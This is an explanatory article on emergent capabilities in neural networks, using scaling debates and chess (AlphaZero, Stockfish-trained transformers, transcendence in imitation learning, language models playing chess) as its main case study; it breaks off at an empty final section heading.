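# Emergent capabilities in neural networks: the chess example and the dispute over whether sudden jumps are real

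## What emergence means and how abilities are measured against scale

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers adjusted by a training procedure, and only in small part from rules that a programmer wrote. As researchers built larger networks, some could do things that nobody had programmed and that smaller networks of the same design could not do. Language models, which produce text, learned to add three-digit numbers, and networks trained on records of human chess games learned to play better than the people in the records. Researchers call such abilities emergent. Since 2022 they have disagreed about whether these abilities really arrive suddenly as networks grow, or only seem to because of how people score the networks' answers. The dispute is partly about evidence and partly about words and graphs, since "emergent" has had several meanings in the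 field, and the same ability can look abrupt or gradual depending on which quantity is on the graph's horizontal axis.

### Parameters, training and loss

A network's parameters are the numbers inside it, and large language models have billions of them. They begin as random values. A training algorithm then feeds examples through the network, compares each output with the desired one, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that makes the desired output more likely. Programmers choose the structure of the network and the algorithm, but they do not write in what the network learns. As CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes in an explainer on emergence, trained language models learn that apples grow on trees even though nobody specifies this by hand.

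A language model handles text as a string of tokens, each of which may be a word, part of a word or a single digit. At each position the model outputs a probability for every possible next token, and training raises the probability of the token that actually came next. The usual measure of success is the cross-entropy loss, where lower is better. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) gives the loss for a single token as −log p(v), where v is the token that actually came next and p(v) is the probability the model gave it. The loss on a text is the average over its tokens. If a model gives the next three tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.01, the loss with natural logarithms is (0.11 + 0.69 + 4.61) / 3, or about 1.8, and most of it comes from the token with probability 0.01.

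Loss falls predictably as models grow, and a scaling law is a fitted curve, usually a power law, that describes the fall. For a model with N parameters, Schaeffer and colleagues use the form L(N) = (N/c)^α, where c is a positive constant and α is a negative one. Taking logarithms gives log L = α(log N − log c), so plotting log L against log N gives a straight line. If α were −0.1 (an invented value), every tenfold increase in parameters would cut the loss by about a fifth. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes lines of this kind that fit dozens of data points over several orders of magnitude. The fit holds as long as model size, training data and length of training grow together, and a shortage of any one limits the gain.

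The line, though, describes an average over a huge variety of text. Ganguli and colleagues compare it to the weather, where a seasonal average is easier to predict than a particular day. One task is a tiny part of everything a model can output, so performance on that task may change suddenly while the overall loss falls smoothly.

### Prompts, benchmarks and metrics

A loss of 1.8 does not show whether a model can add. To find out, a tester gives the model a prompt, a piece of text to continue. A few-shot prompt contains a handful of worked examples, such as two additions with their answers, followed by a third for the model to solve. The model's parameters stay the same, so it uses the examples without further training. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) drew many of its cases from few-shot tests. A benchmark is a fixed collection of test questions.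 BIG-Bench, the benchmark that figures most in this dispute, is a crowd-sourced suite of more than 200 tasks.

The metric is the rule that turns a model's outputs into a score. Suppose the correct answer to an addition problem is 4812 and a model outputs 4813. Exact string match gives 0, as it would for any other wrong answer. Token edit distance counts the token additions, deletions and replacements needed to correct the output, which is 1 here if each digit is a token. Questions with fixed options also allow a choice of metric. Multiple choice grade gives 1 if the right option received the highest probability and 0 otherwise, so on a question with two options, raising the right option's probability from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the score from 0 to 1. The Brier score, which for such a question is the squared difference between the right option's probability and 1, changes from 0.26 to 0.24.

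Chess has a metric of its own. The Elo rating is a number for playing strength, defined so that the gap between two players gives the score to expect when they meet, with a win worth 1, a draw one half and a loss 0:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent − player)/400))

A player rated 200 points below the opponent has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^0.5), or about 0.24 per game, which is about 24 points over a hundred games. Equally rated players each have an expected score of 0.5. The formula uses only the difference between the two ratings, so a rating is meaningful only relative to the pool of opponents it was earned against.

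### From physics to language models

The philosopher George Henry Lewes introduced "emergence" as a scientific term in the 1870s, according to *Emergence* (McKenzie, 2025), a physicist's review of the idea across the sciences. Machine-learning papers, however, usually trace their use of the term to *More Is Different* (Anderson, 1972), a physics essay.

Anderson accepted that everything obeys the same basic laws, but he denied that someone who had those laws could start from them and reconstruct the universe, because new properties appear at each level of complexity. His first example was the ammonia molecule, a small pyramid that turns itself inside out about thirty billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide has the same shape and twice the weight, and flips at a tenth of the rate. Phosphorus trifluoride is heavier still, and nobody observes it flipping at a measurable rate. A sugar molecule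 of some forty atoms made by a living organism keeps its handedness permanently. This permanent handedness is a new property, but the flipping slows gradually across the examples that lead up to it. For mathematically sharp transitions, Anderson turned to the limit of infinitely many particles. The essay that machine-learning researchers cite for emergence therefore describes new properties appearing gradually as well as suddenly.

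Anderson's essay "More Is Different" does not use the word "emergence." McKenzie reports that Anderson first used it in print in 1981, after biologists who admired the essay had introduced him to their vocabulary. A year later, the physicist John Hopfield applied the term to neural networks, describing memory as a collective property of many simple units.

The current use of the term began with large models. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021), in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, used emergence to mean behaviour that is "implicitly induced rather than explicitly constructed". Steinhardt (2021), in *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models*, objected that this better described a self-organising system, and returned to Anderson's definition of emergence as a qualitative change in behaviour that comes from varying a quantity. A few months later, Steinhardt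 (2022), in *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different*, used "emergence" for any qualitative change that arises from an increase in scale and "phase transition" only for the sharp ones. His examples included uranium as a sharp change and specialisation as a more continuous one.

Wei and colleagues adapted Steinhardt's definition to language models, calling an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. CSET observes that this wording mentions neither suddenness nor unpredictability, although Wei's paper plainly excludes abilities that grow gradually and states elsewhere that nobody could predict emergent ones by extrapolating from smaller models. Schaeffer and colleagues then made both properties explicit, as sharpness and unpredictability, and argued that the choice of metric produces them. Within about a year and a half, most people used "emergence" to mean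 the special case that Steinhardt had given a separate name.

### Three senses of the word

Three meanings survive from this history, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

One meaning of "emergent" is that an ability was learned rather than designed. In this sense, as CSET says, everything a neural network can do is emergent, so the word distinguishes deep learning from ordinary programming but not one ability from another. Another meaning is that an ability is absent at small scale and present at large scale. The strictest meaning is that an ability appears suddenly, at a scale nobody could predict.

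A network can learn an ability from examples without acquiring it suddenly. Ganguli and colleagues cite early work on machine translation and speech recognition, in which performance rose smoothly and predictably with the size of the network. The researchers chose these tasks, but the networks learned how to do them from examples. An ability that small networks lack also need not appear suddenly in larger ones. CSET compares this to professional basketball players, who developed abilities they lacked at age five through many small improvements.

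In well-understood physical systems, discontinuity and novelty can occur separately. A liquid's density jumps when it boils, yet McKenzie counts no qualitative difference between liquid and gas, because a suitable path of pressures and temperatures leads from one to the other without any jump. Glasses acquire novel properties through a smooth crossover. There is therefore little reason to assume that discontinuity and novelty occur together in neural networks.

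Rogers and Luccioni (2023), in *Key Claims in LLM Research Have a Long Tail of Footnotes*, counted four uses of "emergent", including one that means "learned from the training data". They also considered a stricter definition, under which an ability is emergent only if nothing in the training data could have taught it, and found no evidence that any language model had such an ability. As one example, they noted that ChatGPT could output plausible and often illegal chess moves, which was no surprise given how many game records are on the web. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, want "emergence" to keep its meaning in complexity science, where it requires that a simpler, higher-level description of the system become available.

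In their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) find no consensus on a definition of emergence, but they call that of Wei and colleagues the most used in academic work. Under that definition, an ability is emergent if it is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. This is also the most convenient definition to hold fixed, because it leaves sharpness and unpredictability to be tested separately.

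### Three horizontal axes

Graphs of emergence plot some ability on the vertical axis. The quantity on the horizontal axis varies, and people confuse three in particular.

Wei and colleagues plot abilities against model scale. Each point on their plots is a separate network, positioned by its training compute (the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train it) or by its number of parameters. The two usually rise together, but DeepMind's Chinchilla has a quarter of the parameters of the company's Gopher model and took similar compute to train. Wei and colleagues concede that no single number captures scale. They also don't treat the scale at which an ability appears as fixed, since better training data may allow a smaller model to acquire it.

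A different graph follows one network through training, with time or the number of training steps on the horizontal axis. Each point is a snapshot of the same network's parameters. The best-known abrupt change on this axis is grokking. In the case Steinhardt describes, networks answered all their training examples correctly after 1,000 steps but almost no unseen ones until around 100,000 steps, when accuracy on the unseen examples rose sharply. A jump during one network's training does not establish how the abilities of finished networks of different sizes would compare.

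The public sees successive products rather than either graph, and those products differ in almost every respect. Rogers and Luccioni compare BERT, a 2018 model with 340 million parameters and about 3.3 billion tokens of training text, with PaLM, a 2022 model with 540 billion parameters and 780 billion tokens. Accuracy on one language-understanding test rose from 70.1% to 95.7%, but nobody can tell from those two points how much of the gain came from size, from data, or from test questions that had leaked into the training text. Recent products can also differ in the code around the model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agentic system as a language model plus a harness, the surrounding code that builds prompts, calls tools and keeps track of the task. A new release can improve a great deal through its harness without any change to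 the model.

Even careful writers mix these axes. In a single sentence, Steinhardt's 2021 essay cites arithmetic that appeared when model size increased thirtyfold and similar abilities that appeared with longer training. McKenzie begins with the public's surprise at the release of ChatGPT, likens it to a phase transition, and says that Wei and colleagues' curves made this perspective rigorous, but those curves compare models of different sizes and don't measure how fast products reached the public.

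### Steep and unforeseeable

Sharpness and unpredictability are also different properties, and a hypothetical example shows this more clearly than real data. In the example, two families of networks, each in five sizes, are tested on one hundred addition problems.

| Parameters | Family A, correct answers | Family B, correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1 | 0 |
| 100 million | 1 | 0 |
| 1 billion | 2 | 0 |
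| 10 billion | 3 | 12 |
| 100 billion | 90 | 24 |

Family A rises steeply, but whether anyone could have predicted the rise depends on what people knew before they trained the largest network. If several earlier families had all jumped at the same value of the loss, and a scaling law had put the network of 100 billion parameters just past that value, a forecaster could have predicted the steep rise to about 90. Family B climbs gently, by twelve answers for each tenfold increase, but someone who had only the three zeros would have had nothing to extrapolate and no reason to expect the climb to start at ten billion parameters instead of a trillion. McKenzie lists discontinuity among the objective characteristics of emergence and unpredictability among the subjective ones, because the same result may surprise one observer and not another.

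How steep a jump looks depends on the plot's axis and the model sizes tested, as well as on the metric. Each row of the table multiplies the number of parameters by ten, and most published plots space their points the same way. On an ordinary axis, the first four networks of Family A would fall in the leftmost tenth of the graph, and the rise from 3 to 90 would be a long slope across the rest. Rogers and Luccioni suspected in 2023 that many reported jumps would turn into smooth transitions if someone trained models between the common sizes of 13, 70 and 150 billion parameters or more. They had no results from such models, but the existing evidence left the question open, because two points at 10 and 100 billion fit a steady climb just as well as a sudden jump at 60 billion.

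## Chess networks that outplay people and their own training games

Networks have learned to play strong chess in three main ways: from games against themselves, from a conventional chess program's evaluations of positions, and from records of games between people. Programmers did not give the networks any chess strategy in these cases, so the ability is always emergent in the sense that it was learned rather than designed. The cases differ in whether smaller networks lacked the ability and whether it appeared suddenly. Some networks trained only to imitate human games came to play better than any of the people they imitated.

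### AlphaZero and its search

DeepMind's AlphaZero started from random parameters and received the rules of chess but no human games. Its network takes a position and outputs a probability p for each possible move and an estimate v of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Before each move, a separate procedure called Monte Carlo tree search uses both outputs to explore continuations from the current position, 800 per move during training. It favours moves that the network rates as probable, that have led to good positions so far, or that it has rarely tried. The move it tries most often is usually better than the network's first choice, because the search has checked the opponent's replies.

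Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, trained the network to minimise

l = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

where z is the actual result of the game, π is the share of the search's visits that each move received, and θ stands for the parameters. The first term penalises wrong forecasts of the result. The second is a cross-entropy loss, with the search's choices in place of the next token, and the third keeps the parameters small. The network learns to output directly what the search took 800 steps to find, and the next search then starts from a better network. So AlphaZero does have a teacher, but the teacher is its own search.

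The chess run lasted nine hours and included 44 million games. It was so short because DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's TPU chips to generate the games and 64 newer ones to train the network. A single chip would have needed about five years to generate the games.

Silver and colleagues tracked AlphaZero's rating during training with games played at one second per move. The rating rose steeply at first, then leveled off. After four hours, or 300,000 of the 700,000 training steps, it passed that of Stockfish, an open-source chess program that had won the 2016 computer championship. The steep rise had ended by then, so AlphaZero did not overtake Stockfish through a sudden improvement. The curve covers only one network, so it can't show whether a smaller one would also have overtaken Stockfish.

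AlphaZero then beat Stockfish by 64 points to 36 in a 100-game match, a margin of about 100 Elo points. ChessBase's *The future is here* breaks this down into 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. Both programs had a fixed minute per move, unlike in chess tournaments. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) reported a longer test in *AlphaZero*, with three hours per game and 15 extra seconds per move. AlphaZero won 155 of the 1,000 games and lost six. It also won matches that began from common human openings and a match against a version of Stockfish with a strong library of opening moves.

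Programmers wrote the search, however, and much of AlphaZero's strength depends on it. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, rated a 2020 version of AlphaZero at 2470 with 400 search steps per move, but at only 1777 when it simply played the network's most probable move. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, trained a much smaller system of the same kind, with 6.3 million parameters, in two and a half days on eight graphics processors. He then measured the finished network at five search budgets, against Stockfish 13 with limits on its own search:

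| Searches per move | Rating |
|---|---|
| None | 1,658 |
| 100 | 2,456 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 |

Every row uses the same parameters, yet the ratings span almost 1,600 points, and each increase in search adds less than the one before. Someone who saw only the last row could easily credit the network with strength that comes from the search.

The strongest chess programs still use search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* cites April 2026 computer-chess ratings of 3652 for Stockfish, which now evaluates positions with a neural network, and 3444 for Leela Chess Zero, an open-source recreation of AlphaZero.

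### Strength against scale in smaller games

Games that take less compute to learn than chess make it easier to test how AlphaZero's method scales. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) used Hex, in which two players take turns placing pieces and the first to connect their own two sides of the board wins. Hex works on a board of any size, so Jones could vary the game's difficulty as well as the compute. He trained about 200 networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and saved 2,800 snapshots. For each amount of training compute, he recorded the best rating any snapshot reached.

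On every board, the curve is flat at the level of random play, then climbs by about 500 Elo points for every tenfold increase in compute, and flattens again at perfect play. In the climbing section, a player with twice its opponent's compute wins about two-thirds of the games. Jones did not know before the experiment whether the curve would contain spikes, which might have marked the discovery of some key insight, but it contained none.

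Below a certain amount of compute, the networks played no better than chance, and above it they improved steadily. Skill at Hex therefore meets Wei and colleagues' definition of emergence, since it is absent at small scale and present at large scale, although it grows gradually once it appears. It was also predictable, because curves fitted to the smaller boards gave good forecasts for the larger ones. With each step in board size, the compute needed to play better than random quadruples, and the compute needed for perfect play grows sevenfold.

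These curves combine two kinds of scale, since an agent can use more compute by being larger or by training for longer. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, isolated the effect of size in two other games. One was Connect Four. The other was Pentago, in which players try to line up five pieces on a board whose quarters rotate. They trained networks with between 4 and 256 units in each hidden layer, repeated each training six times with different random seeds, and gave every network the same large number of training steps. Playing strength γ followed a power law in the number of parameters N:

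γ ∝ N^α

with α = 0.88 for Connect Four and 0.87 for Pentago. Elo is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of γ, so a network with ten times as many parameters rates about 350 points higher. In Connect Four, the trend held until the networks came within about ten points of a perfect player. These size curves have no flat start like the one in Hex, and no jump.

The slope varies between experiments. Neumann and Gros found that playing strength scaled with compute with an exponent of 0.55, or about 220 Elo points for a tenfold increase in compute, which is less than half the figure for Hex. They suggest that the choice of game and network design may explain the difference. They also found that a network's loss on positions labelled by a perfect solver was a poor predictor of how its playing strength would grow, so strength can grow smoothly even if loss does not fall smoothly.

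*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes that someone who has fitted a curve like these can choose how much compute to use for a desired strength before training starts. All three games are much simpler than chess, though, and Jones cautions that the smoothness could be specific to Hex and its simple rules.

### Learning from Stockfish's evaluations

Ruoss and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tested how scale affects networks that play chess. They took 10 million games from Lichess, a free online chess server, and had Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in each position. Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds on each estimate and labelled about 15 billion moves in total. The human games supplied only the positions, because the networks learned from Stockfish's estimates rather than the players' moves.

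The networks are transformers, the design behind most language models. Given a position and one legal move, a network assigns a probability to each of 128 bands of winning chances between 0% and 100%. The program does this for every legal move and plays the one with the highest expected value, without searching any further ahead. For games on Lichess, it also had an added rule that made draws by repetition less likely. When the five best moves all had predicted winning chances above 99%, Stockfish chose among them, because the network tended to switch between winning plans without finishing any of them.

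Memorisation explains little of the result. About 15% of the test positions also occurred in the training data, mostly from the first few moves of a game, but only 1.3% of the puzzle positions did. Three networks trained on the full data scored as follows:

| Player | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| 9 million parameters | 2025 | 88.9% |
| 136 million parameters | 2259 | 94.5% |
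| 270 million parameters | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish 16, 50 ms per legal move | 2711 | 99.8% |

The largest network also reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, but only 2299 against other programs there. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three reasons for the gap: people resign lost positions while programs play on; people and programs rarely play each other, so their ratings are poorly aligned; and programs punish tactical mistakes more severely.

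Playing strength rose gradually with network size in Ruoss and colleagues' measurements, although their conclusion says that strong chess abilities "only emerge at sufficient dataset and model scale". A fifteenfold increase in parameters, from 9 million to 136 million, added 234 rating points, and a further doubling added 40. Puzzle scores also rose gradually, even though a puzzle counts as solved only if every move is right. Schaeffer and colleagues blame this kind of all-or-nothing metric for apparent jumps. Ruoss and colleagues also trained networks of 400,000 to 34 million parameters on 10,000, 100,000 and a million games. Accuracy generally increased with both network size and data, except on the smallest training set, where networks of 7 million parameters or more overfitted, which means they kept improving on the training positions while getting worse on new ones.

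The statement about sufficient scale is true in a weak sense, because small networks trained on little data do play worse. But no particular scale stands out in these curves, and the point where a rising curve reaches "strong" play depends on the standard chosen for "strong".

The paper has one apparent jump, which appeared when Ruoss and colleagues varied the number of layers in a network while keeping the number of parameters fixed. Puzzle accuracy was 54.7% with two layers, 40.5% with four, 79.5% with eight, 81.3% with 16 and 79.5% with 32. The drop at four layers suggests that something went wrong in training that network, and the paper gives only one figure for each depth.

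*Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025) also tested the effect of depth, and found no such leap in an ordinary transformer that predicted the next move. With 10,000 training games, its accuracy stayed between 21% and 24% from one layer to sixteen. A second model, trained on the same games, also learned to predict future moves and positions. Its accuracy rose from 12% with one layer to 27% with two, 36% with four and 43% with sixteen.

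Design also affects how large a network has to be to reach a given strength. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) built a transformer that treats each square of the board as a token and adapts to how pieces move. They trained it on games that Leela Chess Zero had played against itself. With 191 million parameters and no search, it rated 2374, compared with 2299 on the same scale for the largest network of Ruoss and colleagues, and it used less than a fiftieth of that network's computation per move. An older Leela network of almost the same size, also playing without search, rated 2096. A parameter threshold for one family of networks therefore need not hold for another.

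None of the networks that learned from Stockfish matched it, and the largest remained about 400 points behind. Ruoss and colleagues think this kind of training is unlikely to produce a player much stronger than the program that labelled the data. They also trained networks to predict only Stockfish's preferred move. With the same number of examples, these rated about 250 points lower than the networks trained on its evaluations, perhaps because they received no information about the moves Stockfish rejected.

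### Imitating weaker players

If copying a strong program's moves works comparatively badly, copying weak players' moves should work even worse. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Transcendence* with 50-million-parameter transformers trained on Lichess games from 2023. The networks read each game as plain text, one character at a time, without being given a board or the rules. Each training set excluded players rated above a cutoff of 1000, 1300 or 1500. The researchers rated the networks on the Lichess scale through 300 games each against three levels of Stockfish. A network lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

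The networks trained on games between players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached ratings of about 1500, well above everyone in their training games. They did this only at a low sampling temperature, at which a network nearly always plays its most probable move. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outplay the people in its training games.

Zhang and colleagues call it transcendence when a model earns a higher average reward than the best of the experts who produced its data. They first prove that under their assumptions this can't happen at a temperature of 1. A network that imitates k experts perfectly, and samples from the probabilities it has learned, plays like a random choice among them. If R(i) is the average reward of expert i, the network's reward is

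(R(1) + R(2) + … + R(k)) / k

and an average cannot exceed the largest of the numbers in it.

Lowering the temperature changes this. Suppose that in some position the best move has probability 0.40 and four different blunders have 0.15 each. Sampling at temperature T raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At T = 0.5, the probability of the best move becomes

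0.40² / (0.40² + 4 × 0.15²) = 0.16 / 0.25 = 0.64

and at T = 0.25 it becomes 0.93. The players in this example blunder more often than not, but they blunder in different ways, so the best move is still the most common one. Zhang and colleagues describe low-temperature sampling as a majority vote among the experts.

A vote goes wrong when the voters share a mistake. If half the players fall for the same trap, 35% find the best move and 15% play a third move, lowering the temperature to 0.5 reduces the probability of the best move from 0.35 to 0.31, and lowering it to 0.25 reduces it to 0.19. Under the general theorem, a low enough temperature produces transcendence if and only if always playing the most probable move scores higher than the best expert does. Zhang and colleagues prove that this condition holds in two simple cases: when a single expert plays perfectly except for occasional random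 moves, and when each expert plays perfectly in one kind of position and at random in all the rest.

The proofs also assume unlimited data, a learner that can represent any function, and experts who contribute equally to every position. But in real chess games, most positions after about move 15 have occurred only once. The data therefore doesn't show how many different players would move in them, and the network has to generalise from similar positions.

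Evidence from the games still supports the voting explanation. Zhang and colleagues used Stockfish to assess the moves made in 100 games by the network trained on players rated up to 1000. Lowering the temperature to near zero raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 23% to 30%. It raised the estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points on average, but by more than five points in a small number of positions. This is consistent with weak players making reasonable moves most of the time and losing through occasional blunders that differ from player to player.

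The explanation for the failure at 1500 is less well supported. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes random errors, but that a player rated 1500 does not resemble a player rated 2000 who makes such errors. As evidence, they measured how varied the players' moves were in common positions and found the most variety in the data up to 1000 and the least in the data up to 1500. But they compared only three data sets and left out most of the middle of the game, where positions rarely recur. Both successful networks also ended up near 1500, so that level may have been the limit for networks of this size with this training.

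Later, *CHSM8* (Badanin, 2026) trained a larger imitation model, with 210 million parameters, on about a billion games between stronger players, all rated 1800 or more. In 200-game matches, the model beat every opponent, including one with 13 times as many parameters. The opponents were other public models trained without search, rewards or comparisons between preferred and rejected moves. The model reached a rating of 1837 on a scale set by Stockfish. This does not show that it plays better than the people whose games it learned from, because the scale differs from the Lichess ratings used to select the games, and 1800 was the lowest rating in the training data.

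### Other ways to surpass the teachers

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe skill denoising, in which independent errors cancel out, as one of several ways a model can outperform the experts it learns from. They tested it outside chess, with simulated experts who wrote about invented people and places. In one experiment, each expert had the right answer for only 20% of the facts and random wrong answers for the rest. GPT-2, an older OpenAI language model, learned from the writings of 100 such experts and then answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0. On a typical fact, about 20 experts agreed on the right answer, while the other 80 gave scattered wrong answers. At temperature 1, the model's accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert.

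A second route, skill selection, works when experts write more about what they know. For example, a lawyer and a cryptographer might each answer 90% of questions correctly in their own field and 30% in the other's, an average of 60%. If each writes 80% of the text on their own subject, a network that imitates the mixture will be right 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 78% of the time in both fields, which beats both experts' averages without any change of temperature. The impossibility proof of Zhang and colleagues doesn't apply here because it assumes that every expert contributes equally to every subject. Chess data may include some selection of this kind, since players who specialise in an opening supply many of the games that begin with it.

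Abreu and colleagues call the third route skill generalisation. For example, one expert might write that a person was born in a certain town, and another that the town is in a certain country. A network that combines the two facts can name the person's country of birth, although neither expert could. This is closer than denoising to what people usually mean by a new ability. The chess result does not establish such an ability, and Zhang and colleagues warn against reading it that way, saying they found no sign of novel abstract reasoning, "just denoising of errors".

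### Surpassing teachers without scale

Transcendence is defined by comparison with the people who supplied a network's training data, whereas emergence, in Wei and colleagues' sense, is defined by comparison with smaller networks. A network can have either property without the other. Zhang and colleagues did not vary size in their chess experiment, since all their networks had 50 million parameters. Two of the networks outperformed the players they learned from when the researchers lowered the sampling temperature, a setting that can be changed after training without altering any parameters. In a separate simulation, the same researchers trained a simple linear model on labels from five noisy experts. At a low temperature, the model could also outperform the best expert, provided that the experts' errors were varied enough.

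By contrast, the networks that learned from Stockfish became stronger with size but never surpassed it. AlphaZero had no human teachers, and without search, its network plays worse than the search that trained it.

Scale may still affect whether a network can outplay the people it imitates. A network must learn from plain text which moves are legal before it can benefit from choosing the players' most common move, and a very small one might fail to learn this. Researchers could test this by training networks of several sizes on the same games by players rated up to 1000 and evaluating them at the same low temperature. If only the larger networks achieved ratings above 1000, outplaying the players would be an emergent ability in the sense of Wei and colleagues, and results from the intermediate sizes would show whether it appeared suddenly.

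## How general language models play chess

General language models train on text of every kind, and chess makes up at most a small part of it. In 2022, Wei and colleagues listed chess among the tasks that even the largest language models could not do better than chance. Four years later, the best general models in one comparison played like strong club players. Successive releases differ in much more than size, and testers often change the prompt too, so this improvement can't be attributed to size alone, though it would look like an emergent ability on a graph of chess strength against release date.

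### Checkmate in one move

Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022), in *Galactica*, published early chess results for models of several sizes from a single family. Galactica was Meta AI's language model for science. Its developers added 19,426 chess games to the training text, with the players' ratings at the top of each game and the board drawn in letters and dots after every move. They then gave the models positions from BIG-Bench in which one move gives checkmate, and counted how often each model found it:

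| Parameters | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.54% |
| 1.3 billion | 0.43% |
| 6.7 billion | 1.77% |
| 30 billion | 1.29% |
| 120 billion | 3.03% |

A 960-fold increase in parameters raised accuracy by two and a half percentage points, and accuracy fell at two of the four steps up in model size. If a position has about thirty legal moves and one of them gives mate, choosing a legal move at random succeeds about 3.3% of the time. The largest model therefore did roughly as well as random legal play. The smaller models did worse, perhaps because many of their moves were illegal.

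This nearly flat curve could mean that the models learned nothing useful about checkmate, or that the larger ones gave the mating move a steadily higher probability without yet making it their first choice. Accuracy would not show that improvement, and Taylor and colleagues reported no other measure.

The curve is also a poor basis for forecasting. On average, accuracy grew by a factor of about 1.8 for each tenfold increase in parameters. At that rate, a model would need around eight quadrillion parameters to find half the checkmates, far more than any network has had.

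Within a few years, models a tiny fraction of that size passed that mark. In *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation* (2026), GPT-5 solved 96% of a set of mate-in-one puzzles and Gemini 3 Pro solved 84%. These were not the puzzles Galactica was tested on, and the set was probably small, since every score is a multiple of four. Still, no plausible difference in difficulty would explain a gap between 3% and 96%. Size does not obviously explain it either. The chat version of GPT-5 solved only 44%, and Claude Haiku 3.5 solved 8%.

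### The club player of 2023

In 2023, users noticed that OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct played chess far better than the chat models of the time, which often made illegal moves. It was a completion model, which continues the text it receives instead of replying in a conversation, so when given the record of an unfinished game, it continued with the next move. Nicholas Carlini wrote software that lets people play against language models, and Mathieu Acher matched GPT models against chess engines. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* reports that Acher estimated gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct's rating at around 1700 and that the model produced its moves directly, without reasoning in words.

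The model's strength was uneven. A player rated about 1900 lost more games than he won against it, but he found it no stronger than the chat models after an unusual opening that kept the position closed. Another player marched the white king up the board from the second move. The model did the same with its own king and was checkmated on move nine. Its moves were terrible chess, but they were a sensible prediction of how the game would continue, because a game that contains one absurd move is likely to contain more.

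Three common explanations for the model's skill could all be true at once. Web text contains many game records, so a network that learns to predict it also learns something about which moves follow which. This explains the skill, but not its absence in chat models that presumably learned from similar text. Developers train chat models further on conversations, which could weaken an ability that the conversations never use. The ability may also have survived chat training without the prompt bringing it out, because a request for a chess move in a conversation looks nothing like a game record. OpenAI has not published enough about these models for anyone to separate the effects of data and chat training. The prompt is easier to study because any user can change it.

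### One model, different prompts

In 2023, an amateur player tested how the prompt affected the play of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. In ordinary conversation, by move 8 against the amateur, who had chosen an unconventional opening, ChatGPT failed to produce a legal move. Against the weakest level of Stockfish, it failed by move 14. The amateur then used a special initial prompt and resent the full game record every turn, so that the input resembled game records on the web. With this prompt, ChatGPT generally kept to legal moves for 20 to 30 moves, and it checkmated the same level of Stockfish on move 22. Against the next level, it was two queens and a rook ahead on move 33 when it tried to capture its own queen.

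These were only a handful of games, and the weakest level of Stockfish rates about 850. Even so, someone who had tried only the conversational prompt would have concluded that ChatGPT could not play legally beyond the opening. With the better prompt, the amateur estimated ChatGPT's rating at about 1000, still far below gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, so the prompt does not explain the whole difference between the two models. Extra information did not always help either. In another game, ChatGPT also had to write out the position after each move in Forsyth–Edwards notation (FEN), a standard one-line description of a chess position. It got the notation wrong from the start and made an illegal move on move 7.

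The amateur remembered that GPT-4 had needed the special prompt a few months earlier, but in the new games it played legally for a long time without the prompt. If that memory was right, the product had changed under the same name.

Prompts still make a difference in 2026, though a smaller one. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026) used six automatic methods to search for better prompts for eight models, then tested the prompts on 559 Lichess puzzles, with no credit for partial solutions. The starting prompt for every model gave the position, a list of legal moves and a one-sentence instruction to find the best move. With this prompt, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite solved 26.3% of the puzzles, behind GPT-5.6 Luna at 31.7% and Muse Spark 1.2 at 31.9%. Gemini's best new prompts, mostly worked examples, raised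 its score to 33.9%. No method improved Luna's average score, and Muse Spark's best result was 32.7%, so the new prompts moved Gemini from third to first among the three without any change to the models' parameters.

Lesort and colleagues found no gain distinguishable from chance in four of the eight models. When they gave the best prompt for Flash Lite to the other seven models, five got worse. Comparing models with a shared prompt can therefore be unfair, because the prompt may suit one model much better than another. The gains on puzzles also did not clearly carry over to play. In short games against Stockfish, Flash Lite lost an average of 0.56 pawns per move with the original prompt and 0.53 with the new one, a difference well within the variation between runs.

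### Full games and reasoning effort

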